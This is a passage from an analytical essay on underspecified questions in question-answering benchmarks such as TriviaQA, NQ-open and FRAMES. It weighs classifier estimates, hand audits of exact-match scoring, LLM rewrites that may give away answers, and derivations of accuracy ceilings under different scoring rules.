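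Suppose the classifier is 77% accurate on both kinds of question, so that *s* is 0.77 and *a* is 0.23. It would then flag 23% of a benchmark that contained no underspecified questions, but it flagged only 15.9% of TriviaQA. The formula therefore gives −13% as the true share of underspecified questions in TriviaQA, which is impossible, so the error rate from the test set cannot hold for TriviaQA.

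The larger test set makes the mismatch worse. Huang reports separate F1 scores for the two labels on the same 855 questions, for Qwen3-4B with a plain instruction. Those scores imply that the model caught about 75% of the underspecified questions and wrongly flagged about a third of the others. The table shows what the preprint's counts would mean at these rates and under two assumptions that are more favourable.

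| Underspecified questions caught | False alarms | True share in TriviaQA | True share in FRAMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | Impossible (below zero) | 49% |
| 77% | 23% | Impossible (below zero) | 56% |
| 77% | 10% | 9% | 65% |
| 77% | 0% | 21% | 69% |

The true share of underspecified questions in TriviaQA could be from zero to about 21%, depending on a false-alarm rate that nobody has measured on quiz questions. Sampling error is small by comparison, at roughly 2 percentage points either way for 1,000 questions.

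The false-alarm rate is probably lower on TriviaQA. Its quiz questions are full of clues, while many of the labelled test items are requests to an assistant, such as "Find a recipe for gluten-free brownies". Qwen3-4B's accuracy also ranged from 65% to 81% across the three datasets that supplied the test items, and there is no reason to expect either figure to apply to TriviaQA.

The estimate for FRAMES looks more reliable in the table only because every row assumes a false-alarm rate of 33% or less. Huang noticed that the classifier sometimes flagged a question because it failed to identify something the question mentioned, possibly because the model is small. That mistake is more likely on questions that combine several obscure facts. If the classifier wrongly flagged half of the fully specified questions in FRAMES, the true share of underspecified questions would be about 13%.

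The estimate also depends on the prompt. The thesis used the same model with a longer prompt containing 150 worked examples and flagged 9.8% of TriviaQA, compared with 15.9% for the paper's short instruction. The difference is too large to be explained by the choice of sample. The longer prompt's false-alarm rate on the labelled questions was around 30%, the same as the share of Natural Questions it flagged. If that rate held for Natural Questions, almost none of its questions would be underspecified, which is hard to believe given the AmbigNQ results.

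The ranking of the benchmarks is easier to accept than the percentages. TriviaQA came lowest with both prompts, which fits how its writers work. Getting usable percentages would require labeling a few hundred randomly chosen questions from each benchmark by hand and measuring the classifier's errors on them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier could be improved and that they lacked the time and people for some of the expert checks. However, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) already repeats their figure of approximately 16% for the share of TriviaQA questions that are ambiguous, and follows the same protocol to label the benchmark for its own experiments.

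## How much of the error charged to systems comes from these questions?

An underspecified question causes a system to lose a mark only when its answer is right on one reading but missing from the stored list. This happens less often than one might expect from the number of underspecified questions.

Some researchers have estimated how much error these questions cause by manually reviewing answers marked wrong, and others have rewritten the questions to see whether scores rise. Most of the systems in the manual reviews date from 2020 to 2023, so their accuracy figures are out of date. The reasons their answers failed to match the stored ones are less dated, because NQ-open still has the same questions and stored answers.

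### Fifty errors that two systems shared

Xiong and colleagues ran two systems on NQ-open's development questions. One searched for passages that shared keywords with the question and reached 29.7% exact match. The other, which the researchers had built, compared learned numerical representations of questions and passages, so it could find a relevant passage with different wording, and reached 36.7%. Both systems failed on 54.2% of the questions. The researchers read 50 of these shared errors and attributed 16% to ambiguous queries and another 14% to annotation faults.

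If those 50 errors are typical, ambiguity accounts for 16% of 54.2%, or about 8.7% of all development questions. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only eight of the 50 errors. The 95% interval is about 8% to 29% of such errors, or roughly 4.5% to 15.5% of all questions. The better system failed on 63.3% of the questions, so the 8.7% estimate equals about a seventh of its errors.

This leaves out questions that only one system got wrong, which for the better system were another 9.1% of the development set. But the estimate could also be too high, because Xiong and colleagues classified the questions and did not report whether the systems' answers fitted another reading. One of their ambiguous examples is "Where did the super bowl take place this year?", with the stored answer Minneapolis. A system that answered Houston could be right under another reading, since Houston hosted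 the game a year earlier, but one that answered Chicago would be wrong. Another example, "air flow in the eye of a hurricane?", is on their list because it is hard to understand, which is a different fault from a missing constraint.

Ambiguity is also hard to distinguish from faulty annotation. Xiong and colleagues give "When did Brazil lose to in 2014 World Cup?" as an example of an annotation fault. They point out that Germany and the Netherlands are both correct, and they blame the procedure, which showed annotators only one document. But Brazil lost to Germany in the semi-final and to the Netherlands in the match for third place, so one could equally say that the asker didn't specify which defeat they meant.

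*Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) defines a question as ambiguous if it has valid answers that cannot all hold under a single interpretation. Brazil lost to both teams, so the two answers are compatible and the fault lies in the incomplete list. But the question starts with "When", and the paper also counts a malformed question as ambiguous if plausible repairs lead to conflicting answers. This one could be repaired to "Who did Brazil lose to?", which asks for a team, or "When did Brazil lose?", which asks for a date.

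With the two categories combined, 30% of the shared errors come from the benchmark, or about 16% of all development questions, with an interval of roughly 10% to 24%. Combining the categories avoids having to decide which one the Brazil example belongs in, but the resulting figure no longer measures underspecification alone.

### Human ratings in the EfficientQA competition

The EfficientQA competition at the NeurIPS 2020 machine learning conference included a much larger check. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues collected new questions in the same way as Natural Questions and had three human raters assess each answer from eight systems. Each rater worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, decided whether it was ambiguous, and then judged the answer.

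"Definitely correct" meant correct on a usual interpretation of the question, and "possibly correct" meant that the answer could be correct on some interpretation. An answer counted as definitely correct if at least two of the three raters chose that label. It counted as possibly correct if at least two chose either label, so the "possibly" column below includes the definitely correct answers. The last column covers only the questions the researchers classed as unambiguous.

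| System | Exact match | Definitely correct | Possibly correct | Definitely correct, unambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% | 82.6% |
| FB system | 53.3% | 65.2% | 76.1% | 79.1% |
| Ousia-Tohoku Soseki | 50.2% | 62.0% | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| BUT R2-D2 | 47.3% | 59.0% | 70.3% | 69.7% |
| UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% | 42.1% |
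| NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 49.7% |
| UCLNLP-FB (29M) | 26.8% | 32.5% | 41.2% | 28.5% |

MS UnitedQA, Microsoft's entry, had the best exact-match score, 54.0%. Its score rose to 65.8% on the strict human standard and 78.1% on the loose one. About a quarter of the answers that exact match rejected were therefore definitely correct, and another quarter or so were correct on some interpretation.

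To find out why these answers did not match, the researchers examined samples of 50 questions for each label. A question's answers could fall into different categories, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the mismatch | Example (stored answer, then the system's) | Definitely correct | Possibly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | Film behind the musical *Bring It On*: "Bring It On", "2000 film of the same name" | 60% | 22% |
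| Ambiguous entity or event | Gold woman in *Guardians of the Galaxy 2*: Ayesha (character), Elizabeth Debicki (actress) | 20% | 20% |
| Different precision | Where the American industrial revolution began: Pawtucket, Rhode Island (the state) | 14% | 6% |
| Open-ended question | A city in the Midwest: Des Moines, Kansas City | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong stored answer | When Universal Studios became a theme park: 1965, 1964 | 2% | 6% |
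| Ambiguous type of answer | When Naruto learns of Jiraiya's death: an episode title, its air date | 0% | 20% |
| Answer depends on time | Who goes to the Big 12 championship game: Oklahoma, TCU | 0% | 18% |
| Mismatch with the asker's intent | What else the United States faced during the Depression: racial tensions, economic downturns | 0% | 8% |
| Conflicting sources, special conditions or plain error | Largest military base by population: Fort Bragg, Fort Hood | 0% | 10% |

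These shares give a rough estimate of how many points MS UnitedQA lost to ambiguity. The strict standard added 11.8 percentage points to its score, and ambiguity accounts for a fifth of that, or 2.4 points. The loose standard added another 12.3 points. Ambiguous entities and events, ambiguous answer types, time and special conditions account for up to 62% of those, or 7.6 points. The total is about 10 points, or a little over a fifth of the system's exact-match errors. Rewording accounts for nearly the same number of points, but most of them fall under the strict standard. The estimate is rough because the samples pooled answers from all the systems and one question could count in several categories.

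The result is close to the estimate from the 50 errors that Xiong and colleagues examined, but three-quarters of it depends on giving credit for answers that were only possibly correct. That label was generous because raters had to assume the question could have been asked at any time since the web began, so an out-of-date answer could qualify. One system dated the formation of certain iron deposits to "some 185 billion years ago", more than ten times the age of the universe, and its answer was still rated possibly correct.

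Some of the examples could also go in another category. The Big 12 question, used as an example of an answer that changes from year to year, also has an incomplete stored list, like the Brazil question. Oklahoma and TCU played each other in the 2017 championship game, so both answers are right for that year.

Two raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 22.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. Raters agreed far more on whether an answer was definitely correct, with a kappa of 71.4. The researchers suspect that ambiguity is inherently hard to find, so they treated a question as ambiguous if at least one rater did.

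### Scores and rankings on the unambiguous questions

Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues then scored the systems only on questions that no rater had called ambiguous and for which at least three of the five reference annotators had marked a short answer. This left 51.5% of the questions. The three best systems scored 12 to 15 points higher on these questions than on the full set, using the strict standard.

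Ambiguity probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because requiring three annotators to find a short answer also favours questions whose answers are easy to find on the page. The gap between the two human standards, "definitely correct" and "at least possibly correct", is more informative. For MS UnitedQA it was only 3 points on the unambiguous questions, but the published figures imply a gap of about 22 points on the rest, from about 53% to about 75%. That larger gap depends on what the raters thought the asker meant.

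The weakest system did worse on the clear questions, falling from 32.5% to 28.5%. An ambiguous question has more acceptable answers, so perhaps a weak system has a better chance of giving one of them.

The researchers write that the overall rankings stayed the same on the unambiguous questions, and they conclude that ambiguity does not prevent a benchmark from ranking systems consistently. The one exception in their table is MS UnitedQA, which leads the FB system on all questions, 65.8% to 65.2%, but trails it on the unambiguous ones, 78.2% to 79.1%. Every score on the unambiguous subset corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 340, which would make the FB system's lead three questions. A lead that small could easily be chance, so the exception only slightly weakens their conclusion.

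Exact match had a larger effect on the ranking. UCLNLP-FB beat NAVER RDR by 1.4 points on exact match, but raters put NAVER RDR 2.8 points ahead on the strict standard, so the two measures gave different winners for one of the competition's tracks. NAVER RDR seems to have worded its correct answers in ways that the stored lists did not cover. Ambiguity is probably not the reason, because NAVER RDR's lead with raters grew to 7.6 points on the unambiguous questions.

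### AmbigQA's check of 50 answers

AmbigNQ offers a more direct way to separate clear questions from ambiguous ones, because its workers had already searched for every plausible answer. Min, Michael and colleagues, who built the dataset, compared their own system's output with the answer lists by hand for 50 randomly chosen development questions.

Twenty of the questions had a single answer. The system got 13 of them (65%) right, got six wrong, and gave extra answers to the remaining one. The researchers compared the 65% with the roughly 42% exact match that leading systems reached on NQ-open, and suggested that unmarked ambiguity may make NQ-open substantially underestimate performance.

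Thirteen correct answers out of 20 is weak evidence that accuracy is higher on clear questions. The 95% interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the true accuracy on these questions could be almost the same as the overall score. The comparison also mixes hand checking with exact match. A person is likely to accept a rewording that exact match would reject, and the EfficientQA figures suggest that this alone could account for several points.

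The system found at least one valid answer for 21 (75%) of the 28 questions with several answers, so it was not obviously worse at ambiguous questions than at clear ones. It gave the complete list only once. In 15 cases it gave a single valid answer. The researchers thought four of those answers were arguably the most likely ones, such as a song's well-known performer instead of its obscure writer. For the other 11, they found it hard to argue for one answer over another.

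A benchmark that stored only one reading per question would have been least fair on those 11. Suppose each had two readings and the benchmark had stored one at random. The system would then lose five or six marks out of 50, or about 11%, for reasons unrelated to its knowledge. The sample is too small to support that figure on its own, but the figure is in the same range as the estimates from the other two studies.

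### Separating rewording from ambiguity

Checking answers by hand mostly raises scores. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) found that matching text against stored answers often rejects answers that people accept and rarely accepts ones that people reject. The size of the increase depends heavily on how a system phrases its answers, which became obvious once researchers tested language models that reply in sentences.

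Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, collected 1,490 distinct answers from 12 systems to 301 NQ-open questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer without knowing which system had produced it, using a search engine when needed. They disagreed on 202 answers, and a third person settled those. Most of the disagreements involved questions like "what is the corporate tax rate in great britain", which lacks a date, or "who dies in the lost city of z", which has several answers.

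On average, accuracy was 24 points higher than exact match. With no examples in its prompt, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, scored 12.6% on exact match and 71.4% on accuracy. It tended to write long statements, so "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" got no credit when the stored answer was "1995". With 64 examples in its prompt, it scored 33.9% on exact match and 75.8% on accuracy, which put it ahead of all the specialised systems.

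Kamalloo and colleagues then sorted the 493 answers that people had accepted but exact match had rejected. About 50% meant the same as a stored answer. Another 21% answered questions that call for a list, and 15% were more or less precise than the stored answer. Ambiguous questions and wrong stored answers made up the remaining 14%.

On the narrowest definition, ambiguity caused at most 14% of the mismatches, or roughly 3 of the 24 points. The conversion is approximate because the researchers counted distinct answers, not marks. If lists and differences in precision also count as underspecification, the figure rises to about 12 points. Some of these arguably should count, because an asker who wants a month and not only a year could have said so. The case for including list questions is weaker. For example, several people die in *The Lost City of Z*, and under the test in *Diversity is Not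 Ambiguity* all of their names are compatible answers to one clear question.

The low end is close to the 2.4 points that MS UnitedQA lost to ambiguity under the strict standard. Most of the difference between "a few points" and "about 10 points" therefore comes from whether evaluators accept answers to less usual readings and how broadly they define underspecification, and better sampling would not settle either question.

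*AmbigQA* reports that the five annotators of NQ-open's test questions agreed with each other only 49.2% of the time when their answers were compared as text, and attributes this largely to ambiguous questions. But differences in wording seem a likelier cause of much of the disagreement, because the annotators all worked from the same page.

In a later audit, Zhang and colleagues used language models instead of people to search seven benchmarks for alternative answers. They found a valid alternative for 12.7% of questions from Natural Questions, 14.7% from PopQA, 11.1% from HotpotQA and 7.0% from TriviaQA. MuSiQue had the highest share at 19.7%.

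These percentages probably overstate what any one system loses. The researchers sampled answers repeatedly and counted a question if any answer was a valid alternative, whereas a benchmark normally scores one attempt. The method also misses some readings of the questions, but its estimate for Natural Questions is close to those from the older hand checks, and its estimate for quiz questions is much lower.

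### Rewriting the questions

None of these audits changed the questions, so none could show what a system would have answered if the asker had included the missing constraint. To try to find out, Huang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the questions that their classifier had flagged as underspecified in four benchmarks, making each one fully specified and keeping the stored answer unchanged.

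The researchers used two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model answered the questions that the other had rewritten, without access to documents. The researchers scored the answers by token F1 and by a judge score, for which a language model rates each answer's agreement with the reference twice. Each cell in the table gives the scores before and after rewriting.

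| Benchmark | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 → 57.3 | 58.0 → 73.4 | 38.8 → 50.0 | 54.9 → 68.1 |
| HotpotQA | 34.6 → 51.8 | 42.2 → 61.3 | 41.2 → 50.6 | 45.3 → 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 75.8 → 83.6 | 84.3 → 92.8 | 76.0 → 74.4 | 84.3 → 87.6 |
| FRAMES | 24.4 → 41.6 | 27.2 → 51.5 | 37.1 → 46.5 | 42.0 → 54.6 |

Scores rose in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception is Gemini's F1 on TriviaQA, which fell by 1.6 points while its judge score rose by 3.3. Huang and colleagues expected little improvement there, because quiz questions usually contain enough information.

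The choice of metric affects scores about as much as rewriting the questions does. On the original Natural Questions items, the same GPT-4o answers scored 37.0 by F1 and 58.0 by the judge, a difference of 21 points. Rewriting the questions raised GPT-4o's F1 by 20.3 points and its judge score by 15.4. A rewritten question may also make the expected form of the answer clearer, which would raise F1 even if the model had interpreted the original correctly.

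These gains apply only to the flagged questions. Huang's thesis, which used a different prompt, flagged 30% of Natural Questions. At that rate, GPT-4o's gain of 20.3 points on the flagged questions would add about 6 points to its F1 on the whole benchmark, and Gemini's gain of 11.2 points would add a little over 3. For TriviaQA, where the classifier flagged 15.9% of questions, GPT-4o would gain 1.2 points overall. FRAMES would change most, by 9 points for GPT-4o and 5 for Gemini.

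Huang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that incomplete or unclear wording is the main source of error on the flagged questions. In seven of the eight comparisons by judge score, rewriting the questions recovered less than 40% of the lost credit. On Natural Questions, for example, GPT-4o lost 42.0 points on the original items by that score, and rewriting recovered 15.4 of them, or 37%. The exception is GPT-4o on TriviaQA, at 54%. Some of the remaining error on HotpotQA and FRAMES is expected, since both test whether a system can combine facts from several documents and the models had no documents to read.

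### Did the rewrites give away the answers?

Even the smaller gains may be overstated, because the rewriting model saw the stored answer and was instructed to write a question that this answer would indisputably settle. It could add any clue that led to the answer, whereas a person filling in a missing year would normally not know the answer. Huang and colleagues present this as an upper-bound analysis.

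Some of the published rewrites clarify the question fairly. For example, a TriviaQA question asks which month came second in the Roman calendar, and the stored answer is April. The rewrite specifies the early calendar, in which March came first. GPT-4o changed its answer from February to April after the rewrite, which does not mention April.

Other rewrites answer part of the question. One FRAMES question asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. A system is supposed to identify the composer as Franz Liszt and then find his father's cause of death. The rewrite names both Liszt and typhoid fever, so the system only has to find who developed the vaccine. In another FRAMES question, the rewriter replaced "the 6th deadliest single-day terrorist attack in U.S. history" with the Bath School bombing and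 its date. These rewrites remove reasoning steps, so a better score afterwards is weak evidence that the original wording was unclear.

The rewriter also changed questions to fit doubtful stored answers. It changed a question about the richest club in "the championship" to ask which English Premier League club has the highest revenue, which makes Manchester City a possible answer but switches the competition. A HotpotQA question asks for the code name of a landing barge that provided hot meals, and its stored answer is "Operation Neptune", the naval part of the Normandy landings. The rewrite asks for the code name of the naval assault phase of those landings and mentions hot meals in passing. The original question may have deserved a different answer, in which case the problem was the stored answer, not a missing constraint.

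Huang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They measured how many words the questions shared with the stored answers before and after rewriting. Overlap generally rose, often by a statistically significant amount, but they report that every value stayed below 0.1 and conclude that shared words are unlikely to explain the gains. Three values in their table are slightly above 0.1, the highest being 0.107.

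A limit of 0.1 on overlap would not rule out much. If a rewritten question has 20 different words and contains the whole of a two-word answer, their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in either text, is 2/20, or 0.1. Their word-level F1 is about 0.18. The average could therefore be below these levels even if many rewritten questions gave away the whole answer. Such an average could also come entirely from shared common words such as "the" and "of", with no question giving away the answer. It would be more useful to count the rewrites that contain a complete stored answer that the original question did not.

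No check on shared words could catch the Liszt rewrite, because typhoid fever is a clue and not the answer. A fair control would give fully specified questions to the same rewriter, along with their stored answers, and measure whether scores on those questions rise too. The effect of underspecification would then be

effect = (gain on underspecified questions) − (gain on fully specified questions).

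If rewritten clear questions also gained 10 points, for example, about half of GPT-4o's 20.3-point improvement on Natural Questions would be due to the rewriter's help. The preprint has no such control, because Huang and colleagues rewrote only the flagged questions. The abstract they published in July 2026 describes the same upper-bound experiment and mentions no control either. The classifier's false alarms make a control more important, since many of the flagged questions may have been clear to begin with. Any gain on those would have to come from extra clues or a clearer form of answer.

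A second control would show the rewriter the intended reading but not the answer. For a question about the population of New York, the rewriter would see "the 2020 census" but not the figure. Other researchers avoid the problem by starting with complete queries and removing details, for example in work on research agents.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) gives some evidence of such an effect in questions about pictures. It paired 653 questions from Korean online communities with more explicit versions and tested 39 models. The explicit versions raised accuracy by 8 to 22 points, with the largest gains for smaller models. Models with web search did worse on the original questions than models without search did on the explicit ones. But the researchers kept fewer than 1% of some 86,000 candidate questions, so the gains do not carry over to an ordinary sample, and a picture question can leave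 out much more than a date or a name.

### When the stored answer raises the score

Underspecified questions can also make a system look better than it is. If the benchmark's reference answer is based on the default reading but the asker meant something else, a system that assumes the default gets full credit for an answer the asker could not use.

*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a system's score depends on which reading of a question is graded. It used 173 questions about company accounts, each with two correct answers, one for a default reading and one for the reading the imagined user intended. The researchers graded the same outputs against each answer separately. When given text from the company filings, GPT-4o scored 37.0% against the default answers and 12.1% against the intended ones. A benchmark that stored only the default answers would therefore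 have reported a score about three times as high as the share of questions GPT-4o answered as the user intended.

That ratio depends on how Wang and colleagues built the test. They discarded a question if a model that wasn't told the intended reading arrived at it in two or more of ten attempts. Guessing therefore nearly always fails on the remaining questions, whereas real users presumably mean the default reading most of the time. Their choice of default is also debatable. For "What was Meta Platforms' operating income?", the benchmark treats one division's $62.87 billion as the default and the company's total of $46.75 billion as the intended answer, though most people would probably assume the question meant the total.

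The effect still plausibly runs in the same direction on other benchmarks. In a separate study, annotators who saw only the question and the passage recorded the default reading as the correct answer 66% of the time. NQ-open's annotators worked in much the same way, so they probably recorded many default readings too. The hand checks of rejected answers cannot detect the credit systems gain from this, because exact match has already accepted those answers.

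Wang and colleagues also tested three models on 200 AmbigQA questions. Even when given the intended reading, the models answered only 50% to 69% correctly, so a large part of the error on those questions came from something other than ambiguity.

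## Is the error unavoidable?

A system that knows every relevant fact can still lose marks on underspecified questions, because it may answer a reading the asker did not mean. The unavoidable loss depends on how often people intend each reading and on which answers the benchmark accepts.

### The accuracy ceiling

Let P(r | q) be the probability that someone who types the question q means the reading r. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* writes the probability of an answer a as a sum over the readings:

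P(a | q) = Σ P(a | r) P(r | q).

For a system that knows every relevant fact, P(a | r) is 1 if a is the answer to r and 0 if it is not. P(a | q) is then the total probability of all the readings that share the answer a. A system allowed one answer does best by giving the answer with the largest total, so the most it can expect to score is

ceiling(q) = max P(a | q), taken over all answers a.

A benchmark's accuracy ceiling is the average of the ceilings for its individual questions. Suppose half the questions are clear and the other half have two readings with different answers, one meant by 60% of askers and the other by 40%. The ceiling is 100% on the clear questions and 60% on the rest, or 80% overall.

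Extra readings of a question lower the highest achievable score only if their answers differ. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Answers to Interpretations* that "What is the tallest building in the world?" can have the same answer whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The question is still underspecified, but no system loses marks because of it.

### How the scoring rule moves the ceiling

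The 80% figure assumes that the benchmark stores one reference answer, chosen by someone whose reading of the question is as variable as the askers'. If five people choose references independently and the benchmark accepts any of them, a system that gives the more common answer fails only when all five chose the other one. The probability of that is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the ceiling on the ambiguous questions rises to 99%.

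| What the benchmark accepts | Ceiling on the 60/40 questions | Ceiling overall |
|---|---|---|
| One reference from one person | 60% | 80% |
| Either of two independent references | 84% | 92% |
| Any of five independent references | 99% | 99.5% |
| Any of five references, all following the same page | 60% | 80% |
| The default reading only | 100% | 100% |
| The answer to any reading | 100% | 100% |

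The fourth row is closest to how Natural Questions worked, because its five annotators all saw the same page. The 60% in that row assumes that Google picks a page for the more common reading 60% of the time. If that figure were 90%, the overall ceiling would be 95%, even if askers still split 60/40 between the readings. NQ-open probably lies between the third and fourth rows, because annotators can interpret the same page differently. If the page determined the reading for half of the ambiguous questions and annotators chose independently on the rest, the ceiling would be about 90%.

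The scoring rule matters less for a system that scores far below the highest score it could reach. In *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, PaLM, an outdated Google model from 2022, wrote out a reading of each question and then answered it. PaLM scored 44.8% on AmbigQA when an answer to any reading counted as correct, and 41.9% when the answer had to fit the reading it had written. On questions with a missing date, the scores were 35.7% and 29.1%. The stricter rule compares an answer with the model's own reading, so a rule based on what the asker meant would probably lower scores more.

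### Why annotator agreement is not a ceiling

It is tempting to assume that a system can't score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. But two people who choose independently agree with probability

agreement = Σ P(a | q)²,

which for a 60/40 question is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. A system that always gives the commoner answer matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. It does better than another person would because it never gives the less common answer.

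Agreement cannot exceed the top probability, because each term in the sum is at most P(a | q) times the top probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The sum also includes the square of the top probability, so the top probability is at most the square root of the agreement. Both limits also hold for averages over many questions.

Min, Michael and colleagues reported an agreement rate of 49.2% for NQ-open's test questions. By the limits above, the best possible score against one randomly chosen annotator is between 49.2% and about 70%. Accepting any of five annotators' answers can only raise this maximum. The best system in the EfficientQA competition scored 54.0% by exact match on similar questions, which would be impossible if 49.2% were a ceiling.

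The question about where blood goes after the right ventricle shows how far differences in wording can lower such a figure. Of its 25 annotators, six marked "to the lungs", four "the lungs" and four "lungs", which all mean the same thing. Two people picked at random from these 14 would have marked the same string only 30% of the time, or 47% if one ignores the article.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested whether a good guesser can score higher than a single annotator. They pooled 20 people's annotations of each question, took the most popular answer, and scored it against the annotations of five other people. For short answers, the pooled choice had an F1 of 75.7%, compared with 57.5% for one annotator. Some of the gain came from better decisions about whether the page contained a short answer at all. The researchers treat 75.7% as the effective upper bound for a trained model.

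They also found that the most popular short answer accounted for 64% of all the short answers people gave. That is a rough estimate of the top probability among people who share a page, and it falls between the two limits. The 64% figure treats different wordings of the same answer as separate answers, so the top probability for the meaning of the answer must be higher.

### If the words are all the system has

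One view is that the error is irreducible. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) holds that even a "perfect model" cannot resolve an ambiguity in its input. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, add that more training data would not help, because the missing information comes from the user, not the world.

The error is unavoidable for a system that sees only the words of a question and has to give one answer. This is especially true of Natural Questions, because several users had typed each query that Google collected. Two people can type the same words and mean different things, so a query may have no single intention for the system to discover.

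But the unavoidable loss is only the probability of the readings that the best answer leaves out, which may be small. The AmbigNQ test set gives a sense of the range. If all the answers its workers found for a question were equally likely, the ceiling against one random asker would be about 65%, adding up the questions with one, two, three, and four or more answers:

0.44 + 0.24/2 + 0.16/3 + 0.16/4 ≈ 0.65.

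If 90% of askers meant the default reading of every ambiguous question, the ceiling on accuracy would be about 94%. Min, Michael and colleagues describe the answers as "equally plausible", but their annotators did not estimate how many people meant each reading. The size of the irreducible error is therefore unknown, even if all of AmbigNQ's labels are correct.

### Learning the default reading

A defender of single-answer benchmarks would reply that people who ask an ambiguous question usually favor one reading of it. Nahum and colleagues give the example "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?", which could be about Canadian or Australian dollars but usually means American ones. "Alexander Hamilton" is therefore a sensible guess, while a figure from the Australian note is probably not what the asker wanted. The "definitely correct" label in the EfficientQA ratings relies on the same idea,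 and Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues argue that researchers should not avoid questions that require assumptions about what the asker wants.

A system that learns the default reading of a question can satisfy only the askers who meant it. If 90% of askers mean American dollars, a system that assumes this gives one in ten the wrong answer, even if it scores perfectly on the benchmark. Scoring against a single answer is therefore a defensible test of whether a system guesses what most people mean, but not of whether it satisfies everyone.

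The defence also requires that the stored reading is the default. People don't always agree on the default, as the raters of the Super Bowl rings question showed. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* suggests that it can depend on who is asking. Someone who asks "Where is the world cup going to be?" typically wants the host country, but fans who live in that country may want the cities.

Measuring how common each reading is would settle many of these cases, but the available estimates don't measure this. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) assigned probabilities to the answers of 2,553 AmbigQA questions by counting how often Wikipedia states each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 67% and 33%. Anyone who asks for one princess should accept either name,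 so the accuracy ceiling is 100%, not 67%. Wikipedia may also mention a fact often for reasons unrelated to what people ask.

### The date and place that benchmarks strip out

Some of the error may come from the benchmark, because NQ-open leaves out the date and location that a live search engine has. Extra context c can never lower the average ceiling:

average over c of max P(a | q, c) ≥ max P(a | q).

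Context can't lower a system's ceiling, because the system can always ignore it and give everyone the same answer. Suppose the people who ask a 60/40 question live in two countries, half in each. In one country 90% mean the more common reading, and in the other only 30% do. A system that knows the country can give the answer wanted by 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, which raises the ceiling on that question from 60% to 80%. If all the ambiguous questions in the example benchmark were like this, its ceiling would rise from 80% to 90%.

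A date or place seems likely to settle only a minority of NQ-open's ambiguities, which limits how much its ceiling would rise, given SituatedQA's estimate of 16.5% of questions and the 13% share for time in the AmbigNQ sample. A date can also help with some of the other categories. "Where does the new fallout game take place?" refers to an unnamed entity, for example, but the date would show which game was new. However, the date and place would not show which of the two weddings in *Grey's Anatomy* someone had in mind.

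The Harry Potter question shows how easy it is to overestimate the value of knowing the asker's location. Kirchhof and colleagues use it as an example of a question that doesn't specify a country, but the film opened in Britain and the United States on the same day. Knowing that the asker was in Britain would also not show whether they meant the premiere or the general release.

Dataset builders could not fully restore the context of the questions in Natural Questions. Google anonymised the queries and combined those of several users, so a question has a rough date but no single location or search history. Some later datasets supply a date or place with each question.

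Benchmark builders can also leave out underspecified questions. For a match between trivia experts and computer systems, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues excluded questions whose answers depended on the date and those that were "overly ambiguous". Doing so removes most of the unavoidable error from the score, but also many of the questions people really ask.

### Uncertainty in the question and gaps in knowledge

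Researchers often describe these problems with two terms from statistics. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the part that more knowledge would not remove, such as not knowing which film someone means. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, such as not knowing when the film came out. Tomov and colleagues define them so that they add up to the total:

total = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p).

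Here p\* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's. The entropy H(p\*) is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more.

It is less clear which kind of uncertainty a missing constraint creates. The 2025 survey calls it aleatoric. Tomov and colleagues restrict their argument to ambiguity that nobody can resolve and say clarification can help with underspecified questions. Yet one of their two test sets comes from AmbigQA. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* avoids the term "aleatoric" and calls uncertainty about a question's meaning "denotational".

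Kirchhof and colleagues argue that whether the error is avoidable depends on what the system may do next. The uncertainty is irreducible, or aleatoric, if the system has to answer immediately, but reducible, or epistemic, if it can ask the user. They draw on a 2009 paper by the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels only express which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) cites further work with a similar conclusion. The accuracy ceiling likewise applies only to a system that gets the words, gives one answer and cannot ask anything.

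### Can uncertainty measures tell the two apart?

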